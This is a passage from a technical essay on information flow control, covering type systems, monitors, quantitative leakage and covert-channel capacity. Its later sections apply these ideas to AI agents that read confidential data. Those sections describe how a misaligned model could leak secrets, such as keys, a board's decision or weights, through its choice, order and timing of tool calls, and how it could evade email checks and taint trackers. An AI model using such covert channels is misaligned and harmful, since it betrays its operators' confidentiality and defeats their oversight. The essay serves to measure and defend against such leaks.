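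They add that a program cannot leak a uniformly random secret this way in time polynomial in the secret's length. That limit helps protect a long cryptographic key, but not the takeover file, whose secret is only one bit long. Volpano and Smith later closed the gap with a stricter type system, described by Sabelfeld and Myers, that forbids loops with high conditions and all loops inside high branches.

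The theorem also doesn't cover timing. A high branch may contain a long calculation on high variables, which delays the next request. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a remedy by Agat, a compiler that adds a dummy copy of each branch's commands to the other branch so that both take equally long. The cache effects described earlier can still make the times differ.

Exceptions act as hidden branches. If a program divides by a secret that happens to be 0, the error may make it skip a request it would otherwise have sent. A language with exceptions therefore needs rules that raise pc for any command a secret-dependent error could skip.

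The theorem doesn't carry over as is to programs that use randomness, because it compares two runs, and two runs of a program that only flips a coin can differ. Repairing the theorem is easy to get wrong. Volpano and colleagues found a counterexample to another group's published result about programs that choose freely between alternatives. In the counterexample, one alternative sets y to 1, and the other loops forever if x is 1 and sets y to 2 if x is 0. So y can end up as 2 only if x is 0, but the published logic treated y as independent of x.

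Two programs that are harmless alone can leak when they run as parallel threads, as in the earlier example where a long calculation changed which thread wrote last. Smith and Volpano proved a form of noninterference for threads by restricting loops, but they assumed that the scheduler could pick any thread at any time. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that a program can still use up time in a high branch without a loop, by executing many commands. Such a program passes the type check but leaks under a scheduler that has the threads take turns.

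### The branch not taken

A monitor checks a program as it runs by labeling data and passing the labels on to whatever the program computes from it. Monitors suit languages such as JavaScript, in which variables have no fixed types and a program may generate new code while running. But a monitor observes only one run, and stopping a program can itself leak information, as it can in CaMeL. In contrast, *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) notes that a failed check at compile time reveals nothing about the data.

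A simple monitor might raise a variable's label to high whenever the program assigns to it inside a high branch. This program, adapted from *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2010), defeats it:

```
y := 1
z := 1
if h then y := 0 else skip
if y then z := 0 else skip
output(z)
```

| Line | Run with h = 0 | Run with h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y := 1; z := 1 | Both are 1 and low | Both are 1 and low |
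| if h then y := 0 | Branch not taken, so y stays 1 and low | y becomes 0 and high |
| if y then z := 0 | pc is low, so z becomes 0 and stays low | Branch not taken, so z stays 1 and low |
| output(z) | Outputs 0 | Outputs 1 |

In both runs z ends up equal to h with a low label, so the monitor allows the output. The mistake happens in the third line of the run with h = 0. Because y is still 1, its value reveals that h is 0. But the program did not assign to y, so the monitor did not change y's label. The type system would have rejected the program whichever labels the programmer gave y and z, because it checks the assignment y := 0 even when no run reaches it.

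One fix is to keep pc high for the rest of the run after any branch on a secret. The monitor would then block the output in both runs, along with every later low output, including the harmless request at the end of the third program above. Sabelfeld and Myers call this tendency of labels to rise "label creep" and say it makes such systems too restrictive to be generally useful. An AI agent's context label rises in the same way.

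The other fix is to halt any run that is about to assign to a low variable inside a high branch. *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) used this run-time check, now known as the no-sensitive-upgrade rule. In the example, the run with h = 1 halts at y := 0, while the run with h = 0 continues and outputs 0.

An observer who sees no output can still infer that h is 1. Sabelfeld and Russo describe this as turning the implicit flow into a termination leak. This leaks less because a monitored program halts at its first attempt, while an unmonitored one can put an implicit flow in a loop and leak a long secret one bit at a time. Much of that advantage disappears if someone can restart the program with the same secret, as in the retry loop around CaMeL.

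The rule also halts harmless programs:

```
y := 0
if h then y := 1 else skip
output(1)
```

This program would output 1 whatever the secret is, but the rule halts it when h is 1. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues also object that the rule stops a program even if it never uses the affected variable again. Austin and Flanagan's later paper relaxes the rule by adding a third label, for data that would have been low in some other run. The program may then continue after assigning to y, and halts only if it later branches on y.

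A programmer can prevent even that halt by adding an annotation, just before the branch on y, that raises y to high in every run. Austin and Flanagan suggest a trial period in which the monitor automatically inserts this annotation wherever a run would otherwise halt. The system does not guarantee that nothing leaks during the trial.

### Static and dynamic enforcement compared

Sabelfeld and Russo showed that a monitor can match a type system without analysing the branches the program does not take, provided each variable keeps the same label throughout. Researchers had long thought that this was generally impossible. Their monitor keeps a stack of labels, one for each branch or loop the program is currently inside, and halts the run if the program tries to write to a low variable while any label on the stack is high. A run that finishes a high branch has therefore written nothing low inside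 it, so the monitor can safely remove that branch's label from the stack, which avoids label creep.

The monitor gives the same guarantee as the type system, termination-insensitive noninterference, and it accepts more programs. For instance, the type system rejects this one because of the assignment, which no run can ever reach:

```
if l > l then l := h else skip
```

A run-time monitor adds work while the program runs, whereas a type system does all its checking beforehand. The monitor also needs to know where each branch ends. In a structured language the program's text shows this, but when a language model has read a secret, no comparable marker shows when the secret stops affecting its choices.

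The comparison changes if labels can change during a run. Suppose a program sets h to 0 and then executes "if h then l := 1 else skip". This is harmless because h no longer contains a secret. A type system with fixed labels rejects the program, but a flow-sensitive one, which lets a variable's label change from line to line, accepts it. In *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, Russo and Sabelfeld (2010) call a monitor "purely dynamic" if its decisions do not depend on commands further ahead or on the branch not taken. They proved that no such monitor can both prevent leaks and leave unchanged every program that a standard flow-sensitive type system accepts.

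Their proof uses a program much like the last example, with b and l both starting at 0 and low:

```
if h then b := 1 else skip
if b ≠ 1 then l := 1 else skip
output(l)
```

The program leaks h because it outputs 0 when h is 1, and 1 when h is 0. Replacing l := 1 with skip gives a program that always outputs 0. The type system accepts this altered program, so the monitor must let it run. When h is 1, neither program enters the second branch, so the monitor cannot tell them apart and must let the original output 0 as well.

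If we restore that line and replace b := 1 with skip, the program always outputs 1, and the type system accepts this version too. When h is 0, neither this version nor the original enters the first branch, so the monitor has to let the original output 1. The monitor has now allowed both outputs, which leaks the secret.

Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014) warn in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* that carelessly adding changeable labels to a purely dynamic system can open a high-bandwidth covert channel.

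A hybrid monitor avoids the problem by scanning the branch not taken when the program branches on a secret, and raising the label of every variable that branch might have changed. In Austin and Flanagan's example, y would then become high in both runs. Russo and Sabelfeld proved that their hybrid monitors prevent leaks other than those through termination, and accept more programs than the flow-sensitive type system.

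### Jif and the decentralized label model

Labels of high and low assume that everyone agrees about what is secret and who may release it. Myers and Liskov designed the decentralized label model for parties who do not trust one another. A label in this model is a set of policies, each of which names an owner and the readers whom that owner allows. A document that draws on confidential data from both sides of the takeover might have this label:

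{company: lawyer, banker; bidder: lawyer}

Each policy always permits its owner to read, but a person may read the document only if every policy permits it, which here leaves only the lawyer. The company can relax its own policy without asking anyone, for instance by adding an employee as a reader, but the employee still could not read the document because the company cannot change the bidder's policy. A single list of permitted readers would not record who set each restriction.

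Myers's JFlow (1999) added these labels to Java, and the later Jif compiler implements JFlow. A programmer can write a type such as `int{company: lawyer}`. The compiler checks each assignment against the program-counter label, infers many labels that the programmer leaves out, and then removes all the labels to produce an ordinary Java program. JFlow also handles exceptions and objects, which Volpano and colleagues' small language lacked.

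Some labels are unknown until the program runs. A bank, for example, might keep its customers' accounts in one array, with a different label for each. A JFlow program can test a label and act on the result, but the test is a branch, so it could leak information about the label. The compiler therefore raises pc in the branches to cover whatever the choice of label might reveal.

JFlow also has a "declassify" command, which code may use only with the authority of the owner whose policy it relaxes. Myers and Liskov give the example of a password checker that declassifies its yes-or-no answer. They acknowledge that someone could recover passwords by trying every possibility, and say the programmer has decided to accept a leak this small.

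Authority determines who may release information but doesn't limit how much they release. A programmer with the company's authority could declassify h just before the branch in the takeover example, and the compiler would then accept both requests.

### Why such languages stayed rare

Lamba, Taylor and colleagues (2023) write in *Cocoon* that fine-grained control of this kind "is not used widely in practice because it is not practical". They blame slower programs, false reports of leaks, and the need for special languages and compilers. Rewriting a large system in a new language is expensive, and someone has to keep the modified compiler up to date.

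False reports are unavoidable to some extent. Standard type systems reject a program that fetches page A in both branches, or that copies a secret into l and then overwrites it. A cleverer analysis could accept these two, but no analysis can accept every secure program and reject every insecure one. Sabelfeld and Myers show this with a program of the following form, where c is any piece of code that uses only low variables other than l:

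```
if h then (c; l := 1) else skip
```

If c never finishes, the assignment never happens, and the program satisfies termination-insensitive noninterference. If c can finish, the program leaks h. Deciding whether the program is secure would therefore mean deciding whether c ever finishes, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

Adding labels now takes less work. *A Language for Smart Contracts with Secure Control Flow (Technical Report)* (2024) describes a compiler that infers most labels, so that an 87-line contract for a digital token needed only 8 lines of annotations. Lamba and colleagues built Cocoon as a library for the widely used programming language Rust, so it doesn't need a special compiler. They added it to a Spotify client and to Mozilla's Servo browser engine, protecting one secret value in each.

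Cocoon allows code to handle secrets only inside marked blocks, and those blocks may call only functions that change nothing outside themselves. This rule is too strict for one of Cocoon's examples, a game of Battleship. The function that places a player's ships has to update the secret grid. The update is harmless, but the rule forbids it, so the programmers wrapped it in a command that exempts it from the library's checks.

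In *Filament*, Ching, Zhou and Zhang (2026) brought the program-counter label itself to Rust as a library, so that code in a high branch may change high variables but not low ones. They rewrote Cocoon's four example applications and an email program first written in Jif. Their versions eliminated 12 declassifications and unchecked operations that the Cocoon versions had needed only because Cocoon's rules were too strict. The compiler would also have missed a real leak at any of those exemptions.

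## How many bits can permitted actions, their order and their timing carry?

Noninterference forbids any leak, so useful systems often cannot meet it. An election, for example, has to publish a total that depends on secret votes. Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a system leaks, which lets an operator decide whether the amount matters. How much an agent can leak depends mainly on how many patterns of action the observer can tell apart. A few dozen free choices can carry an encryption key, but carrying the weights of a large model would take billions of tasks.

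### Two measures of leakage

Leakage is the amount, in bits, by which seeing the outputs reduces the observer's uncertainty about a secret. Two common measures of uncertainty both start from the probability that the observer gives each possible secret before seeing any outputs.

Let X be the secret and Y what the observer sees. Shannon entropy measures average uncertainty:

H(X) = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x)), summed over all possible secrets x

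Shannon leakage is H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains once the observer has seen Y.

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed a measure that starts from guessing instead. The vulnerability V(X) is the probability of the most likely secret, which is the observer's chance of guessing correctly in one try. V(X|Y) is the average chance after seeing Y. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the improvement:

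log₂( V(X|Y) / V(X) )

In the takeover example, suppose the observer thinks acceptance and refusal are equally likely. Seeing the page removes one bit of entropy and doubles the chance of a correct guess from ½ to 1, so the leakage is 1 bit by both measures. If the observer was already 90% sure that the board would accept, Shannon leakage is 0.47 bits and min-entropy leakage is 0.15 bits.

The measures can disagree by much more than that. Smith compares two programs, which correspond to the following two agents when the secret is a random 128-bit key. The all-or-nothing agent reveals the whole key if the key's last three bits are all 0, and otherwise takes the same actions whatever the key is. The partial agent always reveals the key's last 17 bits.

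| | All-or-nothing agent | Partial agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 16.2 bits | 17 bits |
| Chance of guessing the key afterwards | About 1 in 8 | 1 in 2¹¹¹ |
| Min-entropy leakage | About 125 bits | 17 bits |

The partial agent has slightly higher Shannon leakage, although its key is still safe and the other agent's key is not. *Source-level reasoning* (2024) cites the first of these programs as evidence that Shannon's measures could not explain whether a leak was damaging. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, explains that Shannon's measure is an average, which suits a communication line used many times. A thief may need to succeed only once, so min-entropy leakage is the better measure when the danger is that somebody guesses a key.

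Min-entropy leakage still leaves out how many guesses the thief gets and what happens after a wrong one. Smith gives a third program, which always reveals all but the last three bits of the key. Its min-entropy leakage is also 125 bits, but it is worse than the all-or-nothing program if the thief can try several keys, because eight tries are always enough. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be worse, since the thief knows when it has revealed the whole key.

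Min-entropy leakage can also be zero when the observer has learned something. This can happen with the agent that fetches page A with probability 0.6 if the board accepts and 0.5 if it refuses. An observer who was already 90% sure of acceptance will guess acceptance whichever page the agent fetches, so the chance of guessing correctly does not change. Shannon leakage is above zero and is a better warning here, because many such observations together could change the observer's guess.

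### Counting what the observer can tell apart

If the agent is deterministic, each secret produces exactly one visible pattern of actions. Secrets that produce the same pattern form a group, and the observer learns only which group the secret belongs to.

Suppose there are n groups. The observer's best guess is the most likely secret in the group, so V(X|Y) is a sum of n probabilities, each at most V(X). Seeing the pattern therefore multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most n, and min-entropy leakage is at most log₂ n. Shannon leakage has the same limit, because a result with n possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ n. Smith proved that min-entropy leakage equals log₂ n if all secrets are equally likely. In his election example, six voters can vote in 64 ways but produce only seven totals, so publishing the total leaks log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, and raises the chance of guessing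 every vote from 1/64 to 7/64.

For an agent that samples its actions, Mestel uses a formula by Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi for the largest possible min-entropy leakage:

log₂ Σ max P(y|x), where the maximum is over secrets x and the sum is over patterns y

No term in the sum can exceed 1, so the result is again at most log₂ n. Mestel also proved that an agent cannot raise the ceiling by choosing its strategy at random. If the observer can act too, as a website's owner can by changing a page's content, the count to use is the largest number of patterns possible under any one of the observer's strategies.

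A ceiling of 30 bits means that watching the agent can multiply the chance of guessing the secret by at most 2³⁰, or about a billion. Mestel cites the "miracle" theorem, which extends the ceiling to observers with other aims, such as getting close to the right value. He shows that the ceiling also holds for any other secret related to the one the agent read.

The ceilings for an agent follow from counting:

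| What the agent can vary | Distinguishable patterns | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Ten free choices among eight tools | 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion | 30 bits |
| The order of ten different actions, all of them required | 10! = 3,628,800 | 21.8 bits |
| The second, out of sixty, in which one action happens | 60 | 5.9 bits |
| Ten free choices among eight tools, each at any second of its own minute | 480¹⁰ | 89.1 bits |

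Requiring the agent to take ten particular actions, but letting it choose their order, removes only about a quarter of the capacity of ten free choices. Timing adds a lot of capacity if the observer has a good clock, contributing 59 of the 89 bits in the last row. Letting the agent stop early adds only about 0.2 bits to the 30 bits from ten free choices, because almost all the possible sequences have the maximum length.

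These figures assume that the observer sees only which tool the agent used. Many tool calls have arguments, and an observer who sees those can distinguish far more patterns. If an agent may fetch any of a billion public pages and the observer sees every address, each fetch can carry almost 30 bits, so five fetches could carry a 128-bit key. OpenAI's check that an address is already in a public index would not lower this limit much if the index were that large.

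The ceilings depend only on the agent's options and the observer's view, so an operator can calculate them without knowing anything about the model.

### Noise and the need to look normal

An agent will usually leak fewer bits than its ceiling allows. If network delays vary so much that the observer can only narrow a request's time to a ten-second window, a minute contains six distinguishable times instead of sixty, and the ceiling for one action falls from 5.9 bits to 2.6. If the observer misreads a two-way choice one time in ten, the choice carries 0.53 bits on average instead of 1.

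Noise slows a leak but doesn't necessarily stop it, because the sender can use the kind of code Lampson mentioned. The code's redundancy requires extra actions, and the observer has to know the code.

The task also limits how much the agent can leak. In most steps, perhaps only two of the eight tools would be useful. Ten such choices carry at most 10 bits, unless the agent is willing to do the task badly by choosing the other tools.

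An agent that wants to avoid suspicion must also use each tool about as often as an honest agent would. Suppose an honest agent uses one tool 93% of the time and each of the other seven 1% of the time. An agent that keeps to those frequencies can send at most 0.56 bits per choice on average, which is the entropy of the distribution, compared with 3 bits if it used all eight tools equally often. Sending a 128-bit key would then take about 228 choices instead of 43.

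*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* proposes steganographic capacity as an alternative to Shannon capacity for channels whose users must escape notice. An operator can rely on a lower figure of this kind only if someone knows what honest behaviour looks like and checks the agent against it, and if the agent would rather leak slowly than be caught.

### How leakage adds up over repeated decisions

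The biased agent from the takeover example leaks very little in one run. Suppose the observer starts out thinking acceptance and refusal equally likely. The agent then fetches page A 55% of the time overall. Writing H(p) for the entropy of a two-way choice with probability p, the Shannon leakage is:

H(0.55) − ½(H(0.5) + H(0.6)) = 0.9928 − 0.9855 = 0.0073 bits

A single run raises the observer's chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 55%. If the agent repeats the same biased choice many times while the secret stays the same, the observer can guess more accurately by counting how often the agent fetches page A. The table assumes that each choice is independent and that the observer guesses acceptance when page A makes up more than 55% of the fetches.

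| Runs | Chance of guessing correctly | Sum of the per-run leakages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.007 bits |
| 10 | 63% | 0.07 bits |
| 100 | 84% | 0.73 bits |
| 270 | 95% | 1.97 bits |

The sum is an upper limit on what the observer learns, because later runs mostly repeat what earlier ones revealed. By the last row it exceeds 1 bit, which is all the file contains. A company that ran this agent once would risk little, but 300 runs on the same file would leak the secret almost as surely as if the agent had fetched page A for acceptance and page B for refusal.

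A bias this small is a poor way to send a long secret. At 0.0073 bits per run, sending a 128-bit key would take at least 17,500 runs, even with very good coding.

The total also depends on how the observations combine. Smith compares password guessing, which tests whether a secret equals a particular value, with binary search, which tests whether it is larger than that value. Either test gives a yes-or-no answer that can leak at most 1 bit, and both leak the full bit when all secrets are equally likely. But after twenty equality tests, the observer can distinguish only 21 cases, one for each value tested and one for everything else. Twenty well-chosen comparisons can distinguish 2²⁰ cases, enough to find one value among a million. Agent systems whose labels count a yes-or-no answer as one bit therefore need to add up the bits across answers.

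Mestel found the same split in deterministic systems with a finite number of internal states. He proved that the maximum amount of information they can leak grows either with the logarithm of the running time, which he calls "safe", or in proportion to the running time, which he calls "dangerous". He also gives an efficient algorithm for telling which case applies.

An agent that can choose only when to take a single action is in the logarithmic case. Giving it a day instead of a minute raises the ceiling from 5.9 bits to 16.4. An agent that picks freely among eight tools at every step is in the linear case, because each choice adds 3 bits. Even a logarithmic leak may not be safe in the ordinary sense, since 16 bits is more than enough to encode a four-digit PIN.

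### What termination-insensitive noninterference lets through

Programs that pass the standard type systems can still leak by failing to finish. People in the field often said that such a leak was at most one bit per run. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed that this is wrong for programs that produce output as they run. Their main example works like this:

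```
for i = 0 to largest possible value
    output(i)
    if i = secret then loop forever
```

The program outputs increasing numbers publicly and stops making progress when it reaches the secret, so the last number that appears is the secret. Jif and two other well-known tools, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, accept programs of this kind because the branch on the secret outputs nothing.

Askarov and colleagues then proved that no program satisfying their definition of termination-insensitive noninterference can do much better. After any given output, either the next output appears, with the same value for every secret, or nothing more appears. An observer who waits for up to t outputs can therefore distinguish at most t + 1 cases, and so learns at most log₂(t + 1) bits. The program needs at least 2ᴺ − 1 outputs to reveal every possible N-bit secret with certainty. If the secret is uniformly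 random, watching t outputs raises the chance of guessing it by at most t/2ᴺ.

The result is reassuring only for long secrets. In the paper's experiment on a 3 GHz computer, a program leaked a 32-bit number in under 6 seconds. By the paper's estimate, a credit card number, at about 50 bits, would take 18½ days. At the same rate, a 128-bit key would take more than 10²² years.

An agent would leak data much more slowly if every output were a web request. At one request a second, it could reveal a four-digit PIN in under three hours, but a 32-bit number could take 136 years. The limit also applies only to a single run. With a retry loop like the one around CaMeL, an agent could leak a 128-bit key in 128 attempts.

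### Bits per second and the Orange Book

Timing channels need a measure that takes account of how long each signal lasts. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the capacity of a noiseless timing channel as the largest possible value of

H(X) / E(T)

where X is the signal and E(T) is the average time it takes to send.

Suppose an agent can wait any whole number of seconds from 1 to 60 before each request. If it uses all sixty delays equally often, each request carries 5.9 bits but takes 30.5 seconds on average, so the rate is 0.19 bits per second. The agent can send more bits per second by favouring short delays. If it waits 1 second half the time, 2 seconds a quarter of the time, 3 seconds an eighth of the time and so on, each request carries about 2 bits and takes about 2 seconds. That rate is close to 1 bit per second, the maximum for one kind of request and a clock that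 counts whole seconds, because each second either contains a request or does not.

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense set out what rates it considered tolerable in the Orange Book, its standard for evaluating secure computers. These were guidelines, and they applied to covert channels in systems that held classified data:

| Rate | Guidance | Time to leak a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | High; about the speed of many computer terminals at the time | Under 1.3 seconds |
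| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most environments | More than 2 minutes |
| Above 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to audit use of the channel | Under 22 minutes |

The Orange Book accepted some leakage because slowing a covert channel often slows the computer for everyone else. It considered channels below one bit per second acceptable in most environments, but a channel just under that limit could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about four minutes.

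According to a later guide to covert channel analysis in *The Rainbow Books*, the same series as the Orange Book, the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second "are not justified based on any specific policy", and the right limit depends on what information the system holds.

In the first example, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each about 2 million bits long. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. The guide considered this threat negligible, partly because an auditor would probably notice a channel that had to run for so long. In the second example, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which leaking a key would take more than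 the eight hours it stays in use.

Moskowitz and Kang objected to relying on capacity when secrets are short. Capacity measures the long-run rate, so it does not reflect a burst at the beginning. They described a channel that sends its first bit in 1 unit of time, the next in 2, the next in 4, doubling each time. Its capacity is zero, but it delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 units of time. Another channel might send 100 bits at once and only noise afterwards, and its capacity would also be zero. They proposed a "small message criterion", which accounts for the message's length and how accurately it arrives.

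A limit on an agent's average leak rate is therefore not enough. An operator who allows 0.002 bits per second, averaged over a year, has allowed about 63,000 bits, and the agent might send them all on the first day. It is safer to limit the total number of bits that can leak while a secret remains valuable.

### Which secrets are at risk

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from systems that only a continuous leak at a high enough rate would compromise. The difference between the two is very large for agents. The table assumes ten eight-way choices per task, no noise and no need for the agent to look normal.

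| Secret | Size | Choices needed | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board's decision | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| Four-digit PIN | 13.3 bits | 5 | 1 |
| Credit card number | About 50 bits | 17 | 2 |
| Encryption key | 128 bits | 43 | 5 |
| Email of 3,000 characters, uncompressed | 24,000 bits | 8,000 | 800 |
| One terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion bits | 2.7 trillion | 267 billion |

If a company's agents completed a million tasks a day and every agent leaked as fast as it could, leaking the weights this way would take about 730 years. Adding the timing of each action, at 89 bits a task, would shorten that to about 250 years. Somebody who wanted the weights would do better to try to copy them directly, an explicit flow that filters and limits on outgoing data might catch.

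Keys, passwords and yes-or-no decisions have no such protection, because an agent can send them in a few tasks that look like ordinary work. Short secrets can also give access to long ones. If a thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, the agent needs to leak only the 128-bit key, and five tasks may be enough.

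## What changes when the decision-maker is a misaligned model?

Many tools for tracking secrets ignore implicit flows. This is often reasonable for ordinary software, because its programmers aren't trying to leak anything. It is much less reasonable when a misaligned model chooses the actions, since the model can turn almost any decision in its task into a signal. Stricter methods are also hard to apply to a model, because they rely on a program's text, a label for every secret, and trustworthy decisions about what to release.

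### Why many tools track only explicit flows

Such tools can meet a standard called weak secrecy, which Volpano introduced in *Safety versus Secrecy* (1999). As Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues explain in *Explicit Secrecy*, each run of a program can be recorded as a list of the assignments and outputs it executed, without the tests that decided which ones to execute. This list is itself a program without branches. The original program satisfies weak secrecy if every possible list satisfies noninterference.

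The agent in the takeover example can produce two lists, "fetch(page A)" and "fetch(page B)". Each list does the same thing whatever the secret is, so the agent satisfies weak secrecy even though its choice between them reveals the board's decision.

Weak secrecy also rejects some programs that leak nothing, such as this one, where h is 0 or 1:

```
if h = 1 then output(h) else output(1)
```

The program always outputs 1. But a run with h = 1 produces the list "output(h)", which on its own would output 0 if h were 0. So neither property implies the other.

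The best-known tool of this kind is probably TaintDroid, a modified version of the Android phone system. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) describes how the tool labels private data such as the phone's location, carries the labels through variables, files and messages between apps, and logs any labelled data that leaves the phone. Enck and colleagues monitored 30 popular apps in 2010 and found that 15 sent users' locations to advertising servers. They chose not to track implicit flows because this would have required analysing each app's code, and a cautious analysis would have raised many false alerts.

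King, Hicks and colleagues, in *Implicit Flows*, measured how bad the false alarms could be. In 2008 they ran an extended version of the Jif compiler on six security programs, three that check logins and three that perform cryptography, and checked by hand whether each alarm corresponded to something the program could really do.

| Type of flow | Alarms | Real leaks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
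| Explicit | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Implicit | 870 | 145 | 725 |

A programmer would have had to check five false alarms for every real implicit leak. Of the 870 implicit alarms, 845 concerned exceptions that might occur after the program had examined a secret, and about 85% of those were false, compared with only 30% for ordinary conditionals. But a tool that tracked only explicit flows would have missed 145 of the 162 real leaks.

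Whether those missed leaks matter depends on who wrote the code. Russo, Sabelfeld and Li (2009), in *Implicit flows in malicious and nonmalicious code*, argue that implicit flows in nonmalicious code are often harmless because nobody can use them to leak secrets efficiently. A password check, for example, reveals very little with each attempt. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) found some support for this view in real JavaScript programs. Tracking explicit flows was enough for most of the security problems they studied, although some privacy-related code needed more than that.

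The argument has exceptions even for non-malicious code. King and colleagues describe a function that reports whether a secret number is larger than a number the caller supplies. An attacker can call it repeatedly to find the secret number by binary search.

### When the author wants to leak

Malicious programmers can write as many branches as they like, so Russo and colleagues say defenders should use a type system or a monitor to track implicit flows in malicious code. For this reason, FlowDroid's developers added implicit flow tracking to their tool, which also checks Android apps, in 2013. *FlowDroid Now Supports Implicit Flows* (2013) gives the example of an app that sends the word "hello" 123 times instead of the secret number 123.

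An AI agent can fall partly into both categories. Its code is nonmalicious in the ordinary sense, because the engineers who wrote its loop and tools didn't intend to leak anything. But that code lets the model choose every action. A misaligned model is in the position of a malicious programmer, with the added advantage that it can invent a new signalling rule after reading the secret. Studies of how ordinary programmers write code provide little evidence about what such a model would do.

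The definitions also exclude more in an agent than in a program. Explicit secrecy, Schoepe and colleagues' generalisation of weak secrecy, requires a designer to divide a system into "control" and "state", and covers only changes to the state. In a simple program, control is which commands run next, but in Costa and colleagues' version for agents, it includes the conversation on which the model bases its decisions. The property therefore ignores what an observer could learn from which tool the model decided to call.

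Enck and colleagues concede that "truly malicious apps" can get around TaintDroid, but suggest that using implicit flows to avoid detection is itself a sign of malice, which automatic analysis of the app's code might catch. This is plausible for an app that contains an odd loop in readable code, though they note that many apps are closed-source and deliberately hard to read. It is much less plausible for an agent, because honest agents constantly choose actions based on what they have read, so an action that depends on a document is no sign of malice.

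A misaligned agent may not need a subtle channel, because if it can email anyone, it can attach the file. The apps in the TaintDroid study sent locations to advertisers openly, presumably because nothing stopped them. An operator should therefore deal with explicit flows first, and an agent that can delete a company's records or move its money may pose a more urgent problem than one that can leak one bit. But an agent that expects somebody to check its emails has a reason to signal through its choice of page instead, and better checks on explicit flows strengthen that reason.

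### A neural network has no program counter

The type systems that stop implicit flows raise the program-counter label when a program branches on a secret and lower it again when the branch ends. This method doesn't work inside a neural network. To produce its next piece of text, a standard language model performs much the same multiplications and additions whatever its context contains. A secret in the context changes the numbers, but there is no "if h" statement at which to raise the label and no end of a branch at which to lower it.

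Following labels through the model's arithmetic instead, as a taint tracker does, would mark too much as confidential, because the model combines information from its whole context at every step. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIF* that any piece of the input may influence any piece of the output, so a tracker must label everything after a confidential sentence as confidential. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion about tool calls in *RTBAS* and call it a severe case of label creep.

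The sound fallback is to treat every output as if it depended on the whole context, which is how Costa and colleagues label the model's responses. They add that also enforcing noninterference would essentially mean forbidding any call with publicly visible effects after any call that may read a secret.

Garby and colleagues also give a conversation the combined label of all its messages, but their language has a command that provides something like the end of a branch. A program can copy the conversation, let the model read a secret in the copy, and discard the copy. The original conversation keeps its low label, while any answer from the copy carries a high one. This works because ordinary code outside the model marks where the secret enters and where its influence stops. The programmer still has to know in advance which steps need the secret.

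Zhong and colleagues use a second language model, or a measure of how strongly the output depends on each passage, to select the parts of the context needed for the next call. The software then masks the rest. Masking restricts even a misaligned model, because the model cannot directly use a passage it never receives, though the selection itself might depend on the secret. Masking doesn't help when the secret is relevant to the task. If an employee asks for a briefing on the takeover, the file has to stay in the context. The system may then ask the user to confirm a request to fetch a public page, and the user will see nothing wrong with the request.

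Štorek and colleagues measure influence instead of removing it. They ask how much the model's output would shift if the numbers that represent a passage changed slightly. Let U be a small random change to those numbers, with variance τ in each direction, and let the matrix A describe how strongly the output responds. With standard noise added to the output, the information that gets through is:

½ log₂ det(I + τAAᵀ) bits

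In one example, an agent reads an applicant's CV and obeys a planted instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The measure attributes 82 bits of influence to the planted instruction, 27 to the employer's instructions and 16 to the remaining text, so a monitor could see that the planted instruction, rather than the employer's, had controlled the recommendation.

The measure is limited here because it covers only small changes. For a single input number x, the formula becomes ½ log₂(1 + τa²), where a is the slope of the output at the current value of x. Suppose x is 0 for refusal and 1 for acceptance, and a misaligned model fetches page B whenever x is below 0.5 and page A whenever it is above. The slope is zero at both 0 and 1, so the formula gives 0 bits, but the page reveals the decision completely. A real network would respond more smoothly, and its score would probably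 not be exactly zero.

Štorek and colleagues limit both their analysis and their computer-checked proof to small changes around a fixed prompt. They also found that measurements on a small model can stand in for measurements on one up to 200 times larger. This helps with finding planted instructions, which affect many models in similar ways, but there is no reason to expect a small, honest model to follow a larger model's private rule for leaking.

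### Secrets that no label covers

Costa and colleagues' system derives its labels from the data that tools read. It treats messages from the developer and the user as public by default, and its threat model treats the language model as public too. An agent that has opened no confidential file therefore has a low context label.

The model may still know something confidential. Suppose the company trained it on internal emails, some of which discussed the takeover. The agent could then signal the board's decision without opening the file, so its context label would stay low.

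Noninterference as usually stated doesn't cover this leak. The two-run test changes the high inputs and keeps the program the same, and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are in effect part of the program. The theorem of Garby and colleagues also compares runs that use the same model. A test that covered trained knowledge would have to compare two sets of weights, θ and θ′, from training data that differed only in the secret. For every low input l and every sequence a of visible actions, it would require:

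P(a | l, θ) = P(a | l, θ′)

Checking this directly would mean training the model twice for every pair of secrets. Even then, a small change in the training data would probably shift the probabilities slightly for reasons unrelated to leaking.

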